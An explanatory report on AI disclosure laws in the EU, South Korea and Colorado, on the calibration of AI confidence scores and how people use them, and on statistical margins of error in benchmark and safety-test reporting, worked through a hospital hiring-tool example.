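Article 50 may not help the nurse. She must be told that the hiring tool is an AI if it chats with her, but the chatbot duty does not cover a tool that only scores her application in the background, because the guidelines exclude decision-support systems that people cannot interact with directly. In that case, she has to rely on the rules for high-risk systems.

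### Notices and explanations about decisions

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists two notices that deployers of high-risk systems must give individuals. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. Deployers of the systems in Annex III, which covers hiring, must also inform people when a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Under this second duty, a deployer need only tell a job applicant that she is "subject to the use of the high-risk AI system", so one sentence on the application form would be enough. Both duties take effect with the rest of the high-risk rules in December 2027.

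Some deployers must find out more about a system's risks than they have to tell the people it affects. Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires them to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment covers the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. The deployer must take account of the provider's instructions for use. For example, if the instructions for a hiring tool show that it agreed with recruiters on only 71% of applicants with foreign diplomas, a public hospital has to consider what this means for the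 nurses it might reject.

The hospital must send the results to the national market surveillance authority but does not have to give the nurses a copy. Public authorities must also enter a summary in the EU's public database of high-risk systems. A determined applicant could look up the summary there, but she would find the 71% figure only if the hospital had included it.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of an Annex III system if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI's role and the "main elements of the decision taken", according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems and applies only where other EU law does not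 already provide it.

Suppose the hospital replies that the software scored her application 38 out of 100, that recruiters read only applications scoring 40 or more, and that the score was low because the software did not recognise her diploma. This is a decent explanation because she can point out that the diploma is valid and ask a person to look at it. But it omits the most helpful fact, that the software has a record of giving low scores to people with foreign diplomas whom recruiters then shortlist.

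BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. On that view, a "meaningful" explanation would include a known error rate for people in the affected person's position. Article 86 can be read this way, but a hospital could answer that it only has to explain the individual decision, not the tool's general record.

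The hospital might also dispute when the right to an explanation starts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the postponed high-risk requirements. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, so a deployer could claim it has nothing to explain until those requirements apply. An applicant who asks for an explanation in December 2026 has a reasonable case but could lose.

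### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* page. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reports that companies must clearly label products and services that use generative or "high-impact" AI, and that people must oversee high-impact AI. The employment law firm Littler describes high-impact AI as systems that may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, a category that extends to workplace decisions.

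The act distinguishes between users, who receive an AI product or service, and people whom it affects. With a hiring tool, the label may reach only the hospital using it, not the job applicants. The act also states, as a general principle, that affected people should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind an AI's result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. Like Article 86, this principle covers the reasons for a result but not error rates.

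Colorado has the most detailed US state law on automated decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's earlier AI act, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Illinois has a simpler rule. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, but it does not require them to disclose the AI's accuracy.

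The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences decisions about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The deployer must give notice before using it. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and to explain how to get more information, including the product's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. That person can correct inaccurate data, though not a score or prediction, and can ask for human review where this is "commercially reasonable".

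The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, look at the primary evidence and not default to the tool's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's "material limitations", and developers must give deployers the product's "known limitations". Information about reliability therefore passes from the developer to the employer and the reviewer, but the law doesn't require anyone to give it to the applicant. The product's name and version may be more useful to the applicant than they seem, because rejected applicants and their lawyers can use them to find out whether others have had the same problem.

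| Text | Who receives the information | What they learn | Must it cover how far to trust the output? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | People who deal with an AI or see its content | That it is an AI, or that the content is artificial | No | Applies since 2 August 2026, apart from a short delay for marking by older systems |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Workers and people subject to decisions | That a high-risk system is in use | No | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
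| AI Act, Article 27 | National authority | Groups at risk and likely harms | Indirectly, through the provider's information | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People harmed by a decision, on request | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly | Start date of 2 August 2026, open to dispute |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Users of generative or high-impact AI | That the product uses AI | No | In force since 22 January 2026 |
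| Colorado SB 26-189 | People subject to important decisions | The technology's use, role, name and data | No; limitations go to deployers and reviewers | From 1 January 2027 |

### What the recruiter must be able to understand

The AI Act does more for the person who reads the tool's output. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Under the European Commission text, the instructions must also include information for this purpose where applicable. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

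Neither article mentions confidence scores. If the hiring tool displays "90% sure", the provider should at least explain what the 90% refers to and whether anyone has checked the figure, because a recruiter can't interpret it correctly otherwise. If the tool displays only "suitable" or "unsuitable", the case for making the provider add a number is much weaker. The articles also apply only to high-risk systems. An ordinary chatbot that answers medical questions will often fall outside that category, so its users may be entitled to an Article 50 notice but no information about reliability.

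A duty to keep people aware of automation bias may not change much by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A recruiter with two minutes for each application will probably rely on the score, even if the vendor has trained her well. Even a recruiter with plenty of time can't do much with a general warning, because it doesn't identify the outputs she should doubt. Accurate confidence scores could help her identify them.

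### When "90% sure" is right 70 times in 100

A system is calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$ that it reports,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{reported confidence} = p) = p.$$

Suppose the hiring tool labels 100 of its verdicts "90% sure", and recruiters who read those applications in full agree with 70 of them. If a verdict counts as correct when the recruiters agree with it, a calibrated tool would have been right about 90 times, so this one is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, because with a true rate of 90%, the number correct would vary between batches with a standard deviation of 3, and 70 is more than six standard deviations below 90.

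The number of errors matters most to the recruiter. If she skips the full application whenever the tool is "90% sure", she expects 10 mistakes in every 100 such applications but gets 30.

The vendor could use these results to relabel such verdicts "70% sure", which would be correct on average but might still mislead the recruiter about particular groups. Suppose 90 of the 100 applicants had local diplomas and the tool was right about 66 of them (73%), but it was right about only 4 of the 10 with foreign diplomas (40%). The new label would be about right for the first group but much too high for the second. Ten cases are too few to estimate the second figure reliably, so the vendor should test the tool on more applicants with foreign diplomas before it shows recruiters any number for that group.

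Overall averages can hide even large errors. Imagine a second batch of 100 verdicts that the tool labels "50% sure", of which 70 are also right. Across both batches, the average confidence is 70% and the accuracy is 70%, which looks perfect. A standard measure called expected calibration error avoids this by comparing confidence with accuracy inside each group of verdicts $b$ and weighting each gap by the group's share of all $N$ verdicts:

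$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert = \frac{100}{200}(0.20) + \frac{100}{200}(0.20) = 0.20.$$

These scores also fail to separate right verdicts from wrong ones, because the tool is right as often at "90%" as at "50%". The ability to separate them is called discrimination, and a system can have it even if it is often wrong. For an experiment on how people learn to read AI confidence, *Learning to Trust* (2026) simulated an AI that was right only half the time, but whose confidence scores would let an ideal observer tell its right answers from its wrong ones 97% of the time. A recruiter could do good work with such a tool if she knew how to read the scores.

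### What people do with the information

Real users are far from the ideal observer, but some ways of expressing uncertainty help them. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person doubt, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they copied fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrasing, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

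A few words can determine whether a warning works. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also notes this sensitivity to phrasing, and adds that people often find more precise displays of uncertainty hard to interpret and act on. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a result in which hedging reduced people's confidence and their acceptance of the AI's answers without improving people's accuracy. People gain nothing on balance if they become equally suspicious of right and wrong answers. The standing disclaimer under many chatbots, that AI can make mistakes, risks this effect because it is the same under every answer.

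More detail about uncertainty can make things worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, compared showing uncertainty for single tokens (the words and word fragments that a model produces), for relations within the answer, and for the answer as a whole. Token-level marking made people agree with the AI more, with no sign that they got better at detecting its errors. Showing uncertainty for relations or whole answers made people less confident in their own final answers. People who saw the relation-level display also clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, which should worry regulators. They reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information, and seem to have treated that information as a substitute for checking.

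People also take on some of a system's certainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, people who saw explanations of its verdict, and people who saw neither. Its reported statistics imply 208 participants. The explanations made no difference to how confident people were in their decisions. But in all three groups, people were more confident when the AI was more certain, averaging about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when its certainty was high and 5.5 to 5.7 when it was low. The difference is small, and part of it could be due to easier questions, if those were the ones the AI was certain about. Still, the tool that reports 90% certainty but is right 70% of the time would probably make the recruiter somewhat overconfident.

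Telling people a system's overall accuracy does not ensure that they rely on it appropriately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) told participants that its AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose to only 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. If the AI did as well on these questions as its record suggested, they would have scored far higher by copying it every time. Participants who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting one from the AI. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they illustrate that people can rely on a system too little as well as too much.

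*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people also relied too little on AI in lie detection. Participants saw the AI's overall accuracy, either 54% or 89%, and one of five levels of confidence in each verdict. They wrongly rejected confident verdicts that somebody was lying. People may well want more than a percentage before they accuse someone, which is sensible even when it lowers their score in an experiment.

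The best argument for telling users how confident an AI is comes from work by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) highlights their finding that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that the wording varied with its actual chance of being right, people became better at judging which answers were right.

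### What a duty to show confidence would need

A law that only required every high-risk system to display a confidence score would be easy to satisfy and could do harm. A screening tool whose verdicts are right 70 times in 100 could display "90%" on all of them and still comply. Recruiters would then read fewer applications in full and feel more confident about the ones they skipped.

A sensible rule would first require the provider to test calibration on people like those the deployer will assess, with separate results for groups such as applicants with foreign diplomas. The provider would have to report the number of cases behind each figure and repeat the test when the model or the applicants changed. If the provider could not show that a score was calibrated for some group, displaying "not tested for this kind of application" would be better than displaying a number.

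The duty should also cover what happens after a low score. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* discusses an experiment in which confidence scores made people more willing to accept the AI's recommendations when the scores were higher, but did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A recruiter who sees "55% sure" needs the means to get information the tool lacks, such as time to read the application or permission to phone the nursing school, because from the score alone she mainly learns that she would be guessing.

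A provider should test a display with recruiters before relying on it as a safeguard, and measure how many of the tool's bad verdicts they catch. Asking whether they trust the tool or find the display clear would not be enough. In the token-level experiment, agreement with the AI went up, which a vendor could easily have presented as a success.

The nurse and the recruiter need different information. A rejection letter stating that the tool was "90% sure" would probably discourage her from asking for a review, even though 30 of 100 such verdicts were wrong. She would learn more from two sentences: "When recruiters reread 100 applications that the software had scored like yours, they disagreed with its verdict on 30. You can ask a recruiter to read yours." None of the laws compared here expressly requires a hospital to send her the first sentence.

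## Reporting statistical uncertainty in test results

If recruiters disagree with a hiring tool on 30 of 100 applications, another 100 from the same pool could easily have produced 24 or 37 disagreements. NIST's AI RMF 1.0 calls for "associated measures of uncertainty," which should show how much such a figure could vary by chance, but it doesn't specify which measures to use or how to compute them. In early 2026 NIST published two voluntary, more specific documents, a report on statistical methods (NIST AI 800-3) and a draft on running and reporting tests (NIST AI 800-2).

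### The error in a single score

Most published test results for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose a model answers 158 of 198 questions correctly, or 79.8%. (GPQA-Diamond, a well-known benchmark of graduate-level science questions, has 198.) To see how far luck could have moved this score, treat the 198 questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, of which the model would get a share $p$ right. Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. The variance of one such result is

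$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)(0-p)^2 = p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent results add up, so the total number right has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error is the square root of that:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.798 \times 0.202}{198}} \approx 0.0285.$$

Averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The margin of error is therefore about 5.6 points either way, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74.2% to 85.4%.

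The formula holds only if the questions are independent. If the benchmark has ten questions about each of 20 texts, a model that misreads one text may get all ten wrong, so the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

Good testing practice can also widen the margin of error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government bodies in ten jurisdictions, tells evaluators not to adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. On a 198-question benchmark, that leaves 40 to 59 questions for the final score, and the margin around a score of 80% grows to between 10 and 12 points. An evaluator with a small benchmark would do well to tune on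 fewer questions than the guidance suggests.

### Comparing two models

Now suppose a rival model gets 166 of the same 198 questions right, or 83.8%, and its developer wants to announce that it is better. If the two scores were independent, the variance of the difference would be the sum of their variances:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{0.0285^2 + 0.0262^2} \approx 0.0387.$$

The rival leads by 4.0 points with a margin of error of 7.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 3.5-point deficit to an 11.6-point lead.

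This wastes information, because both models answered the same questions and probably struggled with many of the same ones. If their successes had nothing to do with each other, exactly one of them would be right on about 59 questions. Suppose the real number is 20:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 152 | 6 |
| First model wrong | 14 | 26 |

Give each question +1 if only the rival got it right, −1 if only the first model did, and 0 otherwise. The average is still $8/198$, or 4.0 points, but its standard error is smaller:

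$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{198}\left(\frac{14+6}{198} - \left(\frac{8}{198}\right)^2\right)} \approx 0.0224.$$

The margin of error falls to 4.4 points without any new questions. The interval runs from −0.4 to 8.4, which just includes zero, so the rival is probably better, but its developer hasn't shown it. The same four-point lead would be much more convincing if the rival had won eight questions and lost none, because eight disagreements between two equally good models would split that unevenly only once in 128 tries.

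A reader who has only the two percentages can't do the paired calculation. Developers would have to publish which questions each model got right. They can list these results by question number and keep the text of the questions private, so that later models can't train on it.

The International Network also recommends power analysis, which means calculating before a test how many questions it needs to detect a difference of a given size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point difference between models like these, an evaluator would need about 1,400 questions for the independent comparison and about 480 for the paired one, so a benchmark of 198 questions is too small for either.

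Developers also tend to report many benchmarks at once. If two models are equally good and a developer compares them on 20 independent tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one test shows a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which covers safety benchmarks, separated its main analyses from exploratory ones and adjusted the main results with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant findings. Developers could do the same in model cards, or at least name their main comparisons before running them.

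### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

All of this treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool, which isn't always appropriate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that people often report as one "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that could have been included.

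A developer needs benchmark accuracy to check whether this week's version of a model does worse than last week's on the same 198 questions. A hospital choosing a hiring tool needs something closer to generalised accuracy, because it will use the tool on applications that were not in the vendor's test.

The margin of error depends on whether a result reports benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy, because chance affects results in two ways. Models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, which is variance within questions. The International Network notes that some of this variation remains even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness. Some questions are also harder for the model than others, which is variance between questions. The margin for benchmark accuracy includes only variance within questions, because the questions are fixed. The margin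 for generalised accuracy includes both, because a different sample of questions could have been easier or harder.

Let $W$ be the average variance within questions, $B$ the variance between them, $n$ the number of questions and $K$ the number of times the model attempts each one. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W/K}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalised}} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/K}{n}}.$$

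Take a model that always answers half of 198 questions correctly and gets each of the others right 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 80%. The variance within questions is 0 for the easy half and $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for the rest, so $W = 0.12$. The success rates of 1 and 0.6 each lie 0.2 away from the average, so $B = 0.04$. With five attempts per question, the standard errors are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.024}{198}} \approx 0.011 \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{\frac{0.064}{198}} \approx 0.018,$$

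which give margins of about 2.2 points for the fixed benchmark and 3.5 for the wider population.

| Attempts per question | Margin for this benchmark | Margin for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 points |

More attempts at each question can reduce the margin of error for the score on the benchmark itself toward zero, but the margin for performance on similar questions can't fall below 2.8 points unless the benchmark includes more questions.

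Five attempts at each of 198 questions produce 990 answers, and a developer might mistakenly put $n = 990$ into the simple formula. The resulting 95% interval of ±2.5 points is too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself and much too narrow for accuracy on the wider population of questions. It would contain the model's generalised accuracy only about 83% of the time.

### Mixed models and NIST's results

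Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, a standard method in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the log-odds of a right answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = a_m - d_i, \qquad d_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $a_m$ is the ability of model $m$ and $d_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$. A model with an ability of 1.39 gets a question of average difficulty right 80% of the time. That falls to 60% if the question is one unit harder and rises to 92% if the question is one unit easier. The method is "mixed" because it estimates each ability as a fixed number but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve.

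Assuming that question difficulties follow a bell curve makes the estimates more precise, provided that the curve roughly fits. It wouldn't fit in the worked case above, because the model answered half of the questions correctly every time, and the difficulties of those questions would form a clump far from the rest. Mixed models offer some ways to check for this, but a developer has to run the checks.

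Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models. The results came from GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the study, compares the mixed model with two simpler methods on GPQA-Diamond. One averages over the questions and applies the simple formula for the standard error. The other also uses repeated attempts at each question.

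The three methods gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the intervals were widest with the simple average, narrower with repeated attempts and narrowest with the mixed model. The simple average was valid for generalised accuracy but gave needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model beat a rival on GPQA-Diamond, yet have no good evidence that it would do so on a fresh set of similar questions.

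The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, the 22 models found chemistry harder than physics or biology. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to how hard the questions were for the models. Questions marked "expert" had about the same median difficulty as those marked hard for undergraduates. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. In either case, a claim that a model can answer "expert-level" questions is less informative to a buyer than it seems.

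Separating the two kinds of variance was also useful. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" has arguments to judge as valid or invalid. Performance on the table problems varied more from question to question, while on the logic problems the models were more likely to answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. A developer can look at the table problems that a model keeps missing and perhaps warn users about that type. It would be harder to give users a specific warning about the logic problems, beyond telling them to check every answer.

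### When a test finds no failures

The simple standard error formula does not work for rare failures. If a vendor runs 300 applications through its hiring tool and the tool never invents an employment date, the estimated failure rate is zero, and so is the standard error, because $0 \times 1 / 300 = 0$. Taken literally, this would mean that the tool never invents a date, which 300 tests cannot prove.

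A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no failures. If the rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

or just under 1%. This is an upper 95% bound, and for any large number of trials $n$ it comes to roughly $3/n$. At a hospital with 10,000 applications a year, a rate of 1% would mean 100 applications with invented dates.

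To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the vendor would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. That may be practical for a tool that reads applications, but not when an expert must judge in each trial whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. For the most serious harms, tests alone can seldom show that failures are rare enough to ignore.

Independence matters even more here than for ordinary scores. If the vendor reworded each of 30 applications ten times, and the tool treated all ten versions alike, the test effectively had 30 trials, not 300. The bound is then about 9.5%, roughly ten times what it would be with 300 independent trials. A report that gives only the number 300 hides this difference.

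### NIST's draft on qualified claims

A developer can calculate an interval and still make a claim that the interval doesn't support. On 30 January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, that covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the result. The draft is mainly for technical staff who test AI systems at developers, deployers and outside evaluators, though NIST also wants comments from people who read their reports, such as procurement specialists.

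The draft's part on reporting covers statistical analysis (Practice 3.1), sharing the details and data (Practice 3.2), and "qualified claims" (Practice 3.3). According to Executive Gov, a trade news site, the draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to overgeneralise. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes further advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Readers need the item-level results to make a paired comparison.

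The draft also states, in a passage that the Princeton researchers quote, that the analysis behind an interval "may not statistically account for" the format of the prompt or the conditions of the task. Both can change the result. A model that scores 80% with one set of instructions might score 72% with another that means the same thing. If the evaluator tried only one set, a margin of 5.6 points does not account for the difference.

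Practice 3.3 is the most useful of the three for people who will never read the statistics, because it concerns the sentence that they do read. Take the rival model that got 166 questions right. Its developer might write:

> Our model is better at science than its closest competitor.

A qualified version could be:

> On one run of 198 graduate-level science questions, our model got 166 right and its closest competitor got 158. Of the 20 questions that only one model got right, ours got 14. On similar questions, our model's true lead could be from about zero to 8 percentage points. We used the same prompt for both models and have not tested other prompts.

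The second version limits the claim to one subject, one type of question and one prompt, and it shows that the lead might not be real. A marketing department would choose the first version, and the draft allows this because it is voluntary.

NIST does not appear to have finished AI 800-2. The comment period closed on 31 March, but the International Network's guidance still linked to the January draft. The Network completed that guidance in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST has meanwhile moved on to other kinds of test, and on 24 November it opened comments on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people carry out a task (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

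The advice has still spread, and NIST has presented the draft's ideas to the International Network, whose other members include the EU, the UK and Japan. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (NIST, 2026) reported in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of NIST's efforts. The members' July guidance recommends standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent), and several attempts at each question. It excludes the interpretation of results, so it has no counterpart to Practice 3.3.

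### Agents that succeed some of the time

An average score can be especially misleading for an AI agent, which works through a task in several steps. For example, two agents could each complete 70 of 100 tasks in one run. The first might always complete the same 70 and fail the other 30, while the second has a 70% chance of completing any task on any attempt. Both scores would still have the same margin of error, about 9 points.

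Over five runs, the first agent completes the same 70 tasks every time. The second completes only about 17 tasks in all five runs, because each task has a 70% chance of success and $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. A hospital could give the first agent those 70 tasks and keep the others for staff, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

The Princeton University comment argues that NIST should make this kind of reliability a standard part of testing. It draws on a study of more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study used twelve measures, grouped under four headings taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

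| Property | Meaning | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Outcomes, sequences of actions and resources used |
| Robustness | Performance declines gently when conditions change | Effects of technical faults, changed environments and reworded prompts |
| Predictability | The agent can recognise when it is likely to fail | Whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
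| Safety | Failures do little damage | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the harm is |

Agents often handled technical faults well, such as a service that timed out, but failed when someone phrased the same request differently. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while an overall measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly.

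The researchers call their findings preliminary and note that they used few benchmarks. The models they tested are at least a year old, and much stronger agents have appeared since. The measures should remain useful after the results are outdated, because nobody can tell from a single accuracy figure whether the newer agents are more consistent.

Errors in a benchmark can distort these measures more than they distort accuracy. The researchers found wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. An agent that solves such a task and is rightly confident gets marked as both wrong and overconfident. When they kept only tasks with verified answers, almost all the agents' predictability scores improved. So if a developer reports poor calibration, errors in the benchmark might be the cause.

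The comment and NIST's draft differ most clearly over repeated runs. The draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who ran every task five times, want repetition to be a basic requirement because a single run can't show consistency. Their argument is strong for agents that act without supervision but weaker for a system whose every output a person checks. They make a similar distinction when they say that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be a good assistant but a bad replacement.

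They also recommend that developers report the worst outcomes and how much failures vary in severity. An average failure rate counts an agent that files one document in the wrong folder the same as an agent that deletes a hospital's patient database.

### Which texts require an error bar

Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 expressly requires test results to be reported with a margin of error. The AI Act prescribes none for the accuracy level of a high-risk system or for the evaluation results of a general-purpose model. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but it lets them choose which statistics to include.

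Reporting a score without a margin of error could still break a more general rule, such as SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer tested its model on 20 prompts and announced that it had given no dangerous answers, without saying how many prompts it had used. The true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 14%. A regulator could fairly argue that the omission was misleading, but would have to do so case by case.

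The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a real requirement. The International Network points out that the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that a result is true of the test itself and does not come from flawed methods. Without statistics, signatories would struggle to show this for a small difference between models. But signing is optional, and the results go mainly to the AI Office.

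The texts that mention error bars directly are all voluntary or unfinished. They include NIST's framework, NIST's 800-2 draft, the International Network's guidance, the FDA's draft guidance on medical devices, and NIST's documentation template, where the field for uncertainty estimates is optional.

### Whether to prescribe a formula

A single line in a law could require every published score to include a 95% confidence interval calculated with the same simple formula. The calculation takes almost no effort once the test is over. Buyers could then compare vendors on the same basis, and developers could not choose the method that made their results look best.

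That last advantage matters because the choice of method can greatly affect the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers, including how often the points made by GPT-5.2 and by the best-rated human reviewer were factually correct. When the researchers averaged the results for each paper, the difference in favour of the human was borderline, with a p-value of 0.046. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if none really existed.) When they used a mixed model on the individual points, the p-value was below 0.001. The researchers published both figures, but a company with a product to sell could publish only one.

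NIST takes the opposite view, that there is "no one-size-fits-all formula" and that evaluators should choose a method to fit their goals and data. In August, NIST (2026) similarly introduced a customisable framework for testing many kinds of AI system. The simple formula's flaws support NIST's view. It gives a margin of error of zero when a test has no failures, and the wrong margin when a developer counts repeated attempts at the same question as new questions.

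Some scores have no obvious formula for calculating their uncertainty. In its ARIA pilot programme, NIST (2025) combined expert judgements, users' questionnaires and attempts to break the system's rules into a single risk score out of 10. Three applications scored 2.88, 4.29 and 6.30 on validity and reliability, but NIST reported no uncertainty intervals and listed "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" as work still to do. NIST asks for measures of uncertainty but hasn't yet worked out how to provide them for its own scores, so a law requiring them for every score would probably produce some meaningless numbers.

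NIST is right about the formula, but that doesn't justify requiring nothing. A law could instead require developers to report how many questions they asked, how many times the model attempted each one and how many answers were right. Developers would also have to state whether the score was for the benchmark itself or for similar questions, and whether they chose their statistical method before seeing the results. For a single run on independent questions, any reader could then calculate a simple margin of error. For repeated runs and comparisons, developers would need to publish results for each question, or give them to the regulator if publishing them could help someone cheat on the test.

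The simple interval could be the default for single runs, and developers could use a better one if they explained why. The vendor whose hiring tool agreed with recruiters on 85% of its test applications would need to write only a sentence or two: "We ran the tool once on each of 400 applications, and it agreed with the recruiter on 340. For similar applications, the rate of agreement is probably between 81.5% and 88.5%."

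## Reporting how a safety test was run and what it cannot show

A margin of error does not show whether the answer key is wrong or whether the model lacked a tool that any real attacker would give it.

Developers also have less reason to set up a safety test well than an ordinary benchmark. Careless setups tend to produce low scores, which developers don't want on an ordinary benchmark. But on a test of whether a model can help somebody build a weapon or break into a hospital's network, a low score makes the model easier to release.

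### Validity and reproducibility

A test can fail any of the three conditions that the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) sets for evaluations: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

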